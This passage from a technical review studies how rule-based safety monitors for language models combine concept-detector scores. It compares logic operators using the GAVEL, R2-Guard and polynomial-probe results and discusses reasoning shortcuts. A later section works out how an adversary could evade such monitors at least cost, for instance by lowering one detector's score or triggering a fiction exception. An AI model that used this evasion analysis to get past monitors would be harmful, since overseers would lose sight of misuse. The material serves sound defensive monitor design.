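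A mathematically identical version of the product, which uses logarithms to avoid rounding very small numbers to 0, reached 90.5%. So a difference of about one point can arise without any real change of operator, but the gaps between the three operators are considerably larger. Takemura and Inoue suggest that the product did well because the rules were short and the labels were informative, so scores rarely came close to 0. Each AND joined only two scores, which also made Łukasiewicz's problem less severe.

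Older studies had reached a similar ranking. *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) compared operators on two tasks. In the first, a network learned to recognise digits while other networks learned from rules to predict the sum and product of two digits. The second was text chunking, which divides a sentence into phrases. The paper also cites an earlier comparison on a system that learns logical rules from examples, such as lists of even numbers or family relationships, where the product was again the most reliable operator.

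Medina Grespan and colleagues found that the Łukasiewicz operators preserved logical truths best overall, but training worked best with the product operators. They measured this preservation by averaging a logically true statement's score over all possible inputs. For "A or not A", the average is 1 with Łukasiewicz, 0.83 with the product and 0.75 with the maximum.

They attribute this to the missing gradient. They treat the whole training set as one long AND, which requires every example to receive its correct label, so n can be in the thousands. Łukasiewicz gives no gradient until the average score exceeds (n − 1)/n, and an untrained network's average is far lower. They therefore replaced the Łukasiewicz AND with a plain sum of the scores. Training with the minimum was unstable, so they trained the network with the product first. Because of these changes, their results make both Łukasiewicz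 and the minimum look better than they would on their own.

The formula for "if … then" also made a large difference in the digit task. With 1,000 labelled digits, the networks for sums and products were right 88.0% of the time under one product version of "if … then" and 76.9% under another. The minimum reached 87.3%.

Van Krieken and colleagues found that the ranking can reverse. They trained a network on digit images, using labels for 1% of them and rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit" for the rest. Without any rules, the network recognised 95.2% of digits. When all the operators in the rules belonged to one family, the product was the only one of the three standard choices that clearly improved on this. In another task, about pairs of digits that add up to 9, they changed only the AND and OR operators. Łukasiewicz reached 97.0%, while the product and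 the minimum fell to about 20%, far worse than using no rules.

| Test | Product | Łukasiewicz | Minimum and maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takemura and Inoue: digits correct | 91.7% | 87.5% | 82.9% |
| Medina Grespan and colleagues: text chunking, F1 score with all training data | 89.2 | 87.3 | 85.3 |
| The same, with 10% of the training data | 79.5 | 76.5 | 70.3 |
| van Krieken and colleagues: all operators from one family | 96.5% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
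| van Krieken and colleagues: only AND and OR changed | 20.3% | 97.0% | 20.4% |

The reversal happened partly because a Łukasiewicz AND of two scores often has a gradient, while one over a large batch of examples rarely does. The fixed operators may also have helped, because van Krieken and colleagues had picked them in early experiments together with an AND that closely resembles Łukasiewicz. Neither point fully explains why the other two operators failed so badly.

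Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, also preferred Łukasiewicz, reporting in one sentence, without numbers, that it worked better than the alternatives. Their system learns readable rules for an agent's actions, such as when to move one block onto another. It learns which facts belong in each rule, but the facts themselves are already known to be true or false, so the result is only weak evidence about training detectors.

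The operator that combines many inputs matters when a monitor trains on whole conversations, because a harmful passage can be anywhere among the tokens. In the task with digits that add up to 9, van Krieken and colleagues also varied the OR over many images. A power mean with p = 1.5 did best at 96.9%, compared with 96.1% for the product OR, 95.9% for Łukasiewicz and 95.3% for the maximum. They attribute the maximum's weak result to its gradient, which reaches only one input at a time. A probe that trains on its maximum token score has the same limitation.

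None of these systems is a safety monitor, so their accuracy figures may not carry over to one, although the gradient formulas do. Digits belong to ten distinct classes and the rules of addition have no exceptions, whereas people disagree about what counts as a threat, and a phishing rule only approximates the harm it is meant to detect.

### Changing the operator after training

The best operator for training may not be the best one to deploy. During training, the operator has to pass a gradient to the detectors with wrong scores. A deployed monitor doesn't use gradients, so tolerance of errors and a sensible threshold matter more. For example, a builder could train with the logarithm of the product and then deploy the minimum.

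Such a switch changes what the scores mean. Suppose half of a group of similar conversations satisfy a two-concept rule. A monitor trained on the outcomes with a product AND should learn to give this group 0.5, which it can do by scoring each concept 0.71. If the builder then switches to the minimum, the result becomes 0.71 and passes a threshold of 0.7, although the probability is still 50%. With three concepts, each score would be 0.79, and so would the minimum. The builder has to recalibrate the result or set a new threshold after the switch.

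### Reasoning shortcuts

Detectors that learn only from outcomes can satisfy a rule without learning the intended concepts, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. An example is easy to construct for the rule "writes content AND tells the reader to click". Each pair in the table gives the scores for "writes content" and "tells the reader to click", in that order.

| Conversation | Correct detectors | Detectors swapped | "Writes content" always 1 | Result of AND |
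|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a message with an instruction to click | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Writes a message without one | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Tells the user to click but writes no message | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Does neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

All three pairs of detectors give the right result for every conversation, so the builder can't tell them apart using outcome labels, however many they collect. In the fourth column, the "click" detector has learned the whole rule and the other detector has learned nothing. Changing the t-norm doesn't help, because all t-norms give the same results when the scores are 0 or 1.

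Shortcuts make a readable monitor's explanations unreliable. The alarms may be correct, but the list of concepts behind each alarm is wrong, so a reviewer who relies on the list will look for the wrong things. The detectors are also unsafe to reuse. If another rule contains "writes content" in an OR, the detector that always gives 1 will set off that rule in every conversation.

Takemura and Inoue measured two forms of the problem. In one test, networks had no labelled images of the digit 6 and had to learn it from the rule "if the image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6". A network can satisfy this rule by never recognising an upside-down image as a 9. The network trained with Semantic Loss, an existing method, avoided the answer "9" for 100% of the rotated sixes and recognised 0% of the sixes. Three of the five other existing methods tested also recognised none. Takemura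 and Inoue's method recognised 92.3%, and another existing method, DeepStochLog, recognised 97.7%.

A monitor could fail in the same way with the rule "if a message asks for card details, it asks for personal information", because a card-details detector that always gives 0 satisfies the rule perfectly.

The other test used only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Two wrong readings of the digits also fit all four sums. For example, a network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. No method recognised more than 41.1% of the digits. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 removes the ambiguity, because it fixes the meaning of 2, and the original sums then fix 3 and 4. With this addition, a system called NeurASP reached 97.4% and Takemura and Inoue's method 68.3%, but several others hardly improved. Removing the ambiguity from the rules is therefore necessary but not always enough.

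Takemura and Inoue credit their method's results to a direct link between each network output and one logical statement. Their method uses a form of the Łukasiewicz operators. They did not vary the operator in the shortcut tests, so those tests can't show whether it affects which shortcut a network learns. The operator may have an effect, since it determines which detector changes first.

A builder can make shortcuts less likely by using each concept in several different rules. If "writes content" also appears in a rule for spam that doesn't mention clicking, swapped detectors will give wrong results there. Labelling each concept in a small set of conversations helps more directly. The builder can train on some of these labels and use the rest to test each detector on its own, which is the only reliable way to find a shortcut that leaves every outcome correct.

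## Rule-based monitors that have been built and tested

GAVEL avoids shortcuts of this kind because its detector learns from texts labelled by concept. The phishing rule in the running example comes from this system, which Rozenfeld and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Two other published systems combine evidence differently. R2-Guard puts the scores into a probabilistic model of logical rules, and Truncated Polynomial Classifiers learn the combination from activations without using named concepts.

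### How GAVEL works

GAVEL has 23 concepts in four groups. Seven are instructions to the user, such as "click" or "send money". Three are tasks, such as "creates content", and six are behaviours, such as "threatens" or "poses as a human". The remaining seven are topics, such as taxation or payment tools.

For each concept, such as "making threats", the language model GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short texts. The monitored model was then instructed to revise each text while thinking about the concept, and GAVEL recorded its activations as it wrote the revision. Rozenfeld and colleagues found that this worked better than just feeding the texts to the model. They took the activations from attention, the part of each layer that gathers information from earlier tokens. With these activations, GAVEL detected 95.5% of harmful conversations on average, compared with 82.3% with activations from another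 part of the layer.

One small neural network reads the activations five tokens at a time and scores each of the 23 concepts. Every training text has a single label, but the network can recognise several concepts at once. In 54% of the harmful conversations that GAVEL detected, at least one token had several active concepts.

A concept counts as present if its score passes that concept's threshold anywhere in a window, which in the experiments was usually the whole conversation. GAVEL then applies ordinary Boolean logic. The full phishing rule is:

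*creates content* AND (*tells the user to click* OR *tells the user to provide something* OR *mentions personal information*)

The longest of the nine rules detects romance scams:

*engages emotionally* AND (*buy* OR *click* OR *download* OR *go somewhere* OR *grant access* OR *provide* OR *send* OR *mentions payment tools*) AND (*builds trust* OR *poses as a human*)

None of the nine rules uses NOT. Concepts can count toward a rule even if they appear far apart, such as a compliment in the first message and a payment request in the last.

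### The geometric mean and the missing OR

GAVEL's main results use thresholded concepts, so they involve no formula for combining scores. It needs a formula only for its ROC curves, which require a graded result, and uses the geometric mean of the concept scores. Rozenfeld and colleagues say they chose this mean because it does not shrink as rules get longer and drops sharply if any required concept is missing.

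The drop is sharp only if the missing concept scores close to 0, but a detector's highest score over a long conversation can easily reach 0.2 by chance.

Rule length matters only when several rules share a threshold. Within one rule that uses only AND, the geometric mean has the same ROC curve as the product, so GAVEL's curves for such rules can't be evidence for one over the other.

A larger gap is that the formula covers only rules made entirely of ANDs. Six of the nine rules contain an OR, and the paper gives no formula for these. The choice of formula could matter a lot for the romance rule. In an invented example, "engages emotionally" and "builds trust" score 0.9, and every other concept in the rule scores 0.05. This could be a harmless chat with an affectionate companion. In the scam version, one of the eight concepts covering instructions and payment also scores 0.9.

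| Formula for OR, with the geometric mean for AND | Harmless chat | Scam |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| No OR: geometric mean of all 11 concepts | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The maximum separates the two conversations most clearly because it does not add the eight weak scores together. Averaging all 11 concepts would make the rule nearly useless at any threshold shared with other rules. Reproducing the ROC curves requires knowing which formula produced them.

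### GAVEL's results

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse. For each, GPT-4.1 generated 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on similar subjects, such as questions about the history of an ethnic group for the racism category. They used 50 of the 150 harmful conversations to set thresholds and the other 100 for testing.

The most informative comparison is with a classifier, a single network that reads the same kind of activations but directly predicts which of the nine misuse categories applies. It was trained on 9,000 harmful conversations. GAVEL's average area under the ROC curve was 0.99, and the classifier's was 0.97. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless conversations that raise no alarm.

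| Category | GAVEL: balanced accuracy | Classifier: balanced accuracy | GAVEL: false positives | Classifier: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0% | 35% |
| SQL injection (attacks on databases) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0% | 3% |
| Reinforcing delusions | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0% | 7% |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0% | 3% |
| Election propaganda | 0.98 | 0.75 | 2% | 12% |
| Racism | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0% | 2% |
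| Tax scams | 0.92 | 0.99 | 2% | 1% |
| Romance scams | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | **0.96** | **0.92** | **0%** | **7%** |

Phishing and elections account for most of the difference. Both systems average about 0.96 over the other seven categories, and the classifier did better on SQL injection and tax scams.

Several of GAVEL's false-positive rates differ between the main results and the appendix. The largest differences are for racism and e-commerce scams:

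| Where the figure appears | Racism | E-commerce scams |
|---|---|---|
| Main results | 0% | 0% |
| Comparison with GPT-4 | 2% | 4% |
| Comparison of activation types | 9% | 14% |

The paper does not explain the differences. They barely affect the overall result, because the average balanced accuracy is 0.96 or 0.97 with any of the three sets of figures. But a builder deploying the e-commerce rule can't tell whether it will raise false alarms on almost no similar harmless conversations or on one in seven.

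On ordinary conversations, the ranking reverses, and GAVEL flags more than the classifier. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a collection of varied chats with an AI assistant, and 0.8% from DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues. The classifier flagged 3% and 0%. These figures matter more for a deployed monitor than the results on harmless lookalikes, because most traffic is ordinary. A rate of 8.8% would be far too high for a monitor that blocks replies, but it might be tolerable for a first stage like Anthropic's probe, which escalated about 5.5% of traffic.

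GAVEL was also worse at detecting phishing than other harms on datasets built by others. An automated tool wrote new concepts and rules for three existing benchmarks, and the resulting monitors detected 76% of phishing cases, 97% of political risks, and 91% and 98% of two kinds of hate speech. These results show that new rules can work without much human effort, but Rozenfeld and colleagues report no false-positive rates for these tests, so the results don't show how precise the rules are.

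### What the comparison isolates

GAVEL and the classifier differ in more than their use of rules. GAVEL was trained on short texts about single concepts, which the model revised while thinking about the concept, whereas the classifier was trained on whole harmful conversations, fed to the model unchanged. GAVEL can also report several concepts or none, while the classifier chooses between categories. Neither system was trained on harmless conversations. The classifier flagged 35% of the phishing lookalikes, and it might have flagged fewer if its training had included harmless emails.

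The test is therefore evidence that narrow concepts, their training texts and written rules together work better than a classifier for broad categories. It doesn't show how the operators compare, because every balanced accuracy was computed with Boolean rules and every ROC curve with the geometric mean.

GAVEL's precision may also depend less on its written rules than it appears to. The rule for election propaganda is just *creates content* AND *mentions electoral politics*, which a neutral article about an election would satisfy. When GPT-4 judged the text of the same conversations using the definitions behind the rules, it flagged 30% of the harmless ones about elections. Without the rules it flagged none of these, though it also caught less propaganda. GAVEL flagged only 1% or 2% of them, possibly because its thresholds had been set partly with examples of propaganda, which a reader could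 not tell from the rule's wording.

### R2-Guard: rules in a probabilistic model

Instead of training new concept detectors, Kang and Li (2025), in *R2-Guard*, reuse five existing moderation tools. These tools score broad categories such as self-harm, violence and sexual content. R2-Guard combines the category scores with an overall "unsafe" score, using 52 rules of two kinds:

- 35 direct rules link a category to the final result, as in "if self-harm, then unsafe".
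- 17 indirect rules link categories to each other, as in "if self-harm instructions, then self-harm".

The rules go into a Markov logic network, which assigns a weight to every combination of true and false values for all the categories and for "unsafe". The network multiplies the probabilities of the values in a combination, as if they were independent, and then multiplies the result by e^w for every rule the combination satisfies, where w is the rule's importance. The probability of "unsafe" is the total weight of the combinations in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the total weight of all combinations.

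With only direct rules, this calculation is close to a familiar operator. Let q be the overall "unsafe" score, p₁ to pₙ the category scores and w₁ to wₙ the rule weights. Summing over all combinations gives the odds that the text is safe:

(1 − q)/q × (1 − p₁(1 − e^(−w₁))) × … × (1 − pₙ(1 − e^(−wₙ))).

The learned weights average 5.57, which makes 1 − e^(−w) about 0.996. The odds are then almost exactly (1 − q)/q times the product of all the 1 − p terms. A product OR subtracts that same product from 1. R2-Guard with direct rules therefore ranks texts with the same overall score almost exactly as a product OR would.

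Indirect rules can reconcile conflicting detector scores and stop an OR from counting one harm twice, which no fixed OR can do alone. Suppose "self-harm instructions" scores 0.8 and "self-harm" only 0.3, although the first implies the second. The product OR of the two is 0.86. A strict rule removes the impossible combination, instructions without self-harm, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Of the remaining 0.44, self-harm is true in 0.30, so its probability becomes 0.30 / 0.44 = 0.68. This is also the probability that at least one of the two is true.

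Kang and Li compared the combinations on six benchmarks. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over detection rates. One benchmark, TwinSafety, consists of pairs of safe and unsafe texts that differ in only a few words.

| Combination | Average of six benchmarks | TwinSafety |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of all category scores | 0.833 | 0.642 |
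| Logic Tensor Networks: product for AND, sum for OR | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| R2-Guard, direct rules only | 0.841 | 0.661 |
| R2-Guard, all rules | 0.882 | 0.780 |

Replacing the maximum with direct rules is the closest published test of changing the operator in a monitor of this kind. The direct rules use the same category detectors but combine them with something close to a product OR. They also use the overall score q, so the operator was not the only change. The average rose by only 0.008, and results on three of the six benchmarks got slightly worse. The result for Logic Tensor Networks, an existing method, differs from that of the maximum by even less, but the paper doesn't specify which detectors that method used.

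Most of R2-Guard's gain came from the indirect rules, which encode how the categories relate. They added 0.041, about five times as much as the change from maximum to direct rules. This fits the result from probability theory that separate scores alone do not determine the probability of an AND or OR. The comparison does not show how many harmful texts each method would catch at a fixed false-positive rate.

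The exact rule weights mattered little. On one benchmark, the result was 0.854 with all weights at 0, which switches the rules off, 0.922 with all weights at 5, and between 0.925 and 0.931 with fixed weights from 10 to 1,000. Kang and Li also learned weights from simulated scores, which gave 0.927, so a single large weight for every rule worked just as well. Learning weights from real labelled texts improved results further on the two benchmarks where they tried it.

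Each new category doubles the number of combinations, so considering all of them takes a lot of computation. R2-Guard's faster version groups related categories and handles one group at a time. It had the same average result as the full version and needed about 6% of the reasoning time.

### Truncated Polynomial Classifiers: learned interactions

A builder can also let training determine both the concepts and the rules. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026) extend the linear probe with products of activations. A second-degree classifier starts with the probe's weighted sum of the activations z₁, z₂ and so on, then adds a weighted product for each pair, such as w₁₂z₁z₂ for the first two. Higher-degree classifiers also add products of three or more activations.

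Written rules with product operators have the same form. If the three concepts in the shortened phishing rule score a, b and c, the result is

a(b + c − bc) = ab + ac − abc.

This is a third-degree polynomial in the concept scores, and the rule fixes its coefficients at 1, 1 and −1. A polynomial classifier instead learns its coefficients from labelled examples and multiplies raw activations, which can be negative and usually have no name.

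Oldfield and colleagues train one degree at a time and leave the earlier terms unchanged. The monitor can therefore stop after the linear part when the answer is clear and compute the higher terms only for doubtful prompts. They tested classifiers up to the fifth degree on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts with about 87,000 training examples. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, averaged over five training runs.

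| Classifier | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss 20B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Products of pairs only | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| Small neural network | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial, fifth degree | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe with every model, but by at most 1.35 points, and by only 0.04 with Qwen3. It scored between 97 and 99 on held-out parts of the training data, and 9 to 13 points lower on the test set. The difference between training and test data affected the results far more than the learned interactions did.

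The polynomial can show how much each pair of activations contributed to an alarm. The second-degree version gave a request for nuclear bomb instructions log-odds of 18.11, and the pairs that raised this score most contributed about 0.005 each. The explanation is exact but spread over a huge number of tiny terms, and Oldfield and colleagues concede that it lacks "obvious legibility to humans". They suggest building polynomials from more interpretable features, which would bring the method closer to rules over concepts.

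### Fixed rules against learned combination

The strongest evidence for readable rules is GAVEL's result on phishing, where the classifier flagged 35% of harmless lookalikes and GAVEL flagged almost none. Rules also make it easier to extend a monitor to a new kind of harm. To detect covert advertising in medical advice, Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote the rule *healthcare* AND (*deceptive* OR *promotes something*) AND (*builds trust* OR *role-plays*). It caught 73% of 250 cases with one false alarm in 100 harmless conversations, while GPT-4 caught 24% from the text alone. When a rule raises an alarm, a reviewer can see which concepts triggered it and which words they were detected on.

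Learned combinations have an advantage in principle. With enough labelled conversations, training can account for overlapping concepts, unreliable detectors and harmless combinations, which a fixed rule does not. The best practical evidence is that R2-Guard improved when it learned its weights from real labels, and that the classifier had lower false-positive rates on ordinary conversations. The gains from polynomials over linear probes are too small to add much evidence.

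A single learned detector may sometimes handle a combination without a rule. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple statements only, to tell true ones from false ones. The probes also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and for three of the six topics they did clearly better with "and". The model had apparently computed the truth of the whole statement itself. It is unknown whether the same holds for harm.

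None of these studies compares a written rule with a learned combination of the same named concepts. Logistic regression is the obvious method to try. It would learn one weight for each of GAVEL's 23 scores and could include products of pairs of scores. The result would still be fairly readable, and a builder could check whether its weights agree with the written rule. Until someone runs that test, a written rule is the better default for a builder with few labelled conversations or a policy that already defines the harm by its parts. With thousands of labelled conversations from real traffic, the learned combination would probably detect more.

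### The missing operator comparison

GAVEL's code and data are public, so an experiment on operators would not require new detectors. An experimenter could run the existing network once, save all 23 scores for every token and recombine them with each operator:

1. Keep the detectors, the nine rules and their exact bracketing unchanged. Reduce each concept's token scores to one number in the same way every time, for instance with the maximum, so that differences in pooling do not look like differences between operators.
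2. Combine the scores with minimum and maximum, product, Łukasiewicz, and the geometric mean with a stated formula for OR. Include Boolean rules with separate thresholds as a baseline, and repeat everything with calibrated concept scores.
3. For each operator and rule, set the final threshold on one set of harmless conversations so that the false-positive rate is the same, for example 1%. For the Boolean baseline, adjust the concept thresholds to reach the same rate.
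4. Compare detection rates on new conversations, and check that the false-positive rates still match.

Without matched false-positive rates, an operator could appear better at detecting harm only because its results are higher.

For the three rules without OR, the product and the geometric mean must raise exactly the same alarms once the thresholds match, so any difference would mean there is a mistake in the code. The romance rule, which contains an OR of eight concepts, should show the largest differences between the maximum and the other forms of OR.

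The existing test set is probably too small and too easy. With 100 harmful conversations per category, the difference between detection rates of 95% and 97% is two conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 500 harmless conversations allow only five false alarms, which makes the threshold imprecise. Since every operator scores the same conversations, the experimenter can at least compare two operators by counting the conversations that only one of them catches. If there are six such conversations and the same operator catches them all, a result this one-sided would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

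GAVEL's areas under the ROC curve are close to 1, so no operator could improve them much. Harder cases would be more informative, especially harmless conversations that contain every required concept except one, and harmful conversations in which one concept is present but scores low. The operators' results differ most in these cases because each operator handles a low score differently.

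## How the operator changes the cost of evasion

Random errors raise some detector scores and lower others, but an adversary looks for the easiest way to lower the monitor's final score, which depends on the operator. A builder can compare operators by calculating how far the detectors' scores would have to fall before the alarm stops.

### The smallest fall that stops the alarm

Suppose a harmful conversation scores 0.9 and 0.8 on two concepts, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. The table shows the smallest total drop in the two scores that brings the combined score down to the threshold.

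| Operator | Result before | Smallest total fall | Scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz AND | 0.70 | 0.20 | Any two that add up to 1.5 |
| Product AND | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.90 and 0.56 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 and 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.90 and 0.28 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.85 | 0.70 | Any two that add up to 1.0 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Product OR | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0.29 and 0.29 |
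| Łukasiewicz OR | 1.00 | 1.20 | Any two that add up to 0.5 |

When a monitor takes the minimum of two concept scores, an evader only has to bring the lower score down to the threshold. Reducing only the lower score is also the easiest way to evade a monitor that uses the product AND or the geometric mean. With the maximum, the evader has to bring both scores down to the threshold, because either one could keep the alarm on.

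At a fixed threshold, adding a concept to a t-norm AND can never make evasion harder, and adding an alternative to an OR can never make it easier. In the AND case, any drop in scores that keeps the shorter rule from firing also keeps the longer one from firing. If five concepts each score 0.9, their arithmetic mean stays above 0.5 even when two of the scores drop to 0, but their geometric mean falls to about 0.5 when just one drops to 0.05.

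When a nested rule uses minimum for AND and maximum for OR, the total fall in scores needed to evade it is easy to calculate if no concept appears twice and each score moves separately. Evading an AND takes the smallest fall that would evade any one of its parts, while evading an OR takes the sum of the falls for all its parts. Suppose a phishing rule requires "writes content" and either "tells the reader to click" or "asks for personal information", with a threshold of 0.5. If a message scores 0.9 for the first concept and 0.8 for each of the other two, evading the OR takes a total fall of 0.6, but lowering "writes content" by 0.4 is enough to evade the whole rule. Adding a third alternative to the OR would not make the rule harder to evade.

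### Equal false-positive rates

The table above is a poor guide to choosing an operator because it uses a threshold of 0.5 for all of them. At that threshold, the Łukasiewicz AND raises an alarm when the two scores add up to more than 1.5, the arithmetic mean when they add up to more than 1.0, and the Łukasiewicz OR when they add up to more than 0.5. These three operators therefore apply the same test with different cutoffs, which is why their evasion costs are 0.20, 0.70 and 1.20. The product AND and the geometric mean also differ from each other only in their cutoffs.

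In the invented example below, each operator instead uses the threshold that gives it a 1% false-positive rate. A harmless conversation's two concept scores are independent, and each exceeds a value s with probability (1 − s)⁴, so about 6% of scores exceed 0.5. In the second column, a tenth of the harmless conversations are near misses, in which one concept is present and scores 0.9. The harmful conversation still scores 0.9 and 0.8.

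| Formula | Total fall, no near misses | Total fall, 10% near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (Łukasiewicz AND, arithmetic mean) | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Product OR | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Product (product AND, geometric mean) | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Minimum | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | 0.23 | No alarm to begin with |

The Łukasiewicz AND was the easiest operator to evade at a fixed threshold, but it is now among the hardest. The Łukasiewicz OR can't be included in the first comparison because it gives 1.4% of the harmless conversations a full score of 1. Near misses matter even more than the choice of operator. They force the threshold for the maximum up to 0.9, which is too high to catch the harmful conversation, and they leave little difference between the sum, the product and the minimum.

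The effort needed to evade a monitor also depends on how each detector's scores are scaled. Adding up the drops in score assumes that a drop of 0.1 is equally hard to cause in every detector, which is unlikely when the detectors were trained differently. A builder can check this by having people reword harmful conversations without changing their meaning and recording how far each score moves. A detector whose score moves a lot under such rewording is a poor choice for a required concept in an AND.

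### When one change moves several scores

An adversary lowers the scores by changing the text, and one change can lower several scores at once. If both scores in the first example fall by the same amount, the minimum reaches 0.5 when each has fallen by 0.30, and the maximum when each has fallen by 0.40. The earlier totals of 0.30 and 0.70 apply only if each score has to be lowered separately. With five detectors at 0.9, separate reductions must total 0.4 to bring the minimum to 0.5 and 2.0 to bring the maximum to 0.5, but a change that lowers all five scores by 0.4 does both.

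For linear probes that read the same activations, geometry shows how much a second detector adds. A linear probe's threshold is a flat boundary in the space of activations, and the shortest way across it is straight along the probe's weight vector. Suppose two probes are joined by OR, both raise an alarm, and each is a distance R from its boundary. If θ is the angle between their weight vectors, the shortest shift that silences both has length

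R / cos(θ/2).

| Angle between the probes | Shortest shift that silences both |
|---|---|
| 0° | R |
| 60° | 1.15 R |
| 90° | 1.41 R |
| 120° | 2 R |

Two probes with the same weights are no harder to evade than one. If n probes are at right angles to each other, the shortest shift in activations that evades them all grows with the square root of n, so four probes only double it. Rewording the input may not be able to produce that shift, in which case evasion requires a larger one.

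Detectors that use different signals are harder for an attacker to evade at the same time. This may help explain why the probe and the text classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* let through fewer attacks when combined than either did alone.

### Exceptions

NOT gives an adversary a second way to stop the alarm. In the rule "makes a threat AND NOT writes fiction", the final score falls if the threat score falls or the fiction score rises. Suppose the threat detector gives 0.9 and the fiction detector gives 0.1, so that "NOT writes fiction" scores 0.9. If AND takes the minimum, lowering the threat score by 0.4 or raising the fiction score by 0.4 brings the final score down to a threshold of 0.5.

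An attacker can evade the monitor by changing either score by the same amount, but raising the fiction score is probably easier than lowering the threat score because it doesn't require weakening or disguising the threat. The fiction detector therefore has to be hard to trigger falsely, even though it never raises an alarm itself.

False positives from an exception detector are also harder to notice than those from an ordinary concept detector. They cancel correct alarms, and nobody reviews a conversation that raised no alarm, whereas an ordinary detector's false positives contribute to false alarms that reviewers see. If the detector for a fiction exception fires in 5% of conversations that contain a real threat and no fiction, the rule misses at least 5% of those conversations, however good the threat detector is.

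Three design choices limit the damage:

- The exception can have a strict threshold of its own. If "writes fiction" counts only above 0.95, its score has to rise by 0.85 in the example instead of 0.4.
- The monitor can evaluate the exception in the same window as the threat. Otherwise one passage of fiction anywhere in a long conversation excuses every threat in it.
- An exception can send the conversation to a slower check instead of cancelling the alarm.

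### Identity checks, where AND and OR swap roles

Research on fingerprint and face recognition dealt earlier with the reverse of this problem. An identity check accepts a person when the combined score reaches a threshold, so an impostor tries to raise scores. This makes AND more robust than OR. An impostor who starts with scores of 0.1 and 0.2 and needs 0.5 has to raise them by a total of 0.70 if the system takes the minimum (AND), but only 0.30 if it takes the maximum (OR). These are the totals from the first table with AND and OR exchanged.

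*Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) recounts that researchers first assumed combining several biometric traits made a system safer, because an impostor would have to fake all of them. Later studies found that faking one can be enough if the combination rule doesn't account for that possibility. For example, if a perfect fake raises one score to 0.9 while the other stays at 0.2, the average is 0.55 and the impostor gets in, whereas the minimum is still 0.2.

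Those later studies assumed that a fake scores as well as the real trait. Biggio and colleagues found that this was rarely true of the fake fingerprints and faces they examined, whose scores mostly fell between those of impostors and genuine users. They therefore model a fake's score as

α × genuine score + (1 − α) × impostor score,

where α varies randomly between 0 and 1. An α near 1 stands for a very good fake. Assuming perfect fakes overstates the danger and can lead designers to rules that perform needlessly badly when nobody is attacking.

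The same method would work for a safety monitor, with harmful and harmless scores in place of genuine and impostor ones. A builder could mix harmful and harmless scores in varying proportions for one detector at a time and see how often the monitor still raises an alarm under each operator. This needs labelled conversations but no examples of attacks.

### Votes on altered spam messages

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compares an OR, a majority vote and an AND on the same spam detectors. The OR, which the paper calls the "minority" rule, flags a message as spam if at least one detector votes for it. The "majority" rule requires votes from more than half of the detectors, and the AND, called the "consensus" rule, requires votes from all of them. This is pooling, since every detector looks for spam.

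They tested spam messages with small changes that leave the meaning readable. The table covers the models they trained themselves. The averages cover the eight kinds of change that survived delivery to a real phone or did not need a delivery check.

| Detectors and rule | Unaltered spam detected | Altered spam: average | Altered spam: hardest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best three, minority | 99.7% | 96% | 83.4% |
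| Best three, majority | 99.2% | 81% | 45.4% |
| Best three, consensus | 90.8% | 46% | 18.4% |
| All seven, minority | 99.7% | 96% | 85.0% |
| All seven, majority | 89.0% | 31% | 17.6% |
| All seven, consensus | 51.0% | 4% | 2.0% |

The minority rule was by far the most robust. Adding four weaker detectors hardly affected it but severely weakened the other two rules. Some of the seven detectors caught less than a fifth of the altered spam, and under the consensus rule any one of them can block a detection.

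The comparison does not hold false-positive rates equal. Salman and colleagues report these rates only for the minority rule, where they rise from 2.9% with three detectors to 11.4% with seven. The 11.4% is hard to explain, because an OR cannot raise more false alarms than its members do in total, and the seven models' separate rates add up to only 6.4%. The two sets of rates may come from different versions of the models.

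The results for seven publicly available models are consistent, and they show that an OR can increase false positives. With the best three models, the minority rule detected 45% of spam with the hardest kind of change and flagged 0.8% of legitimate messages. With five, it detected 82% of that spam but flagged 13.8% of legitimate messages. One model that flags 13% of legitimate messages on its own almost certainly caused most of the increase in false positives. A builder would need to raise that model's threshold before using it in an OR, and might lose part of the gain in detection.

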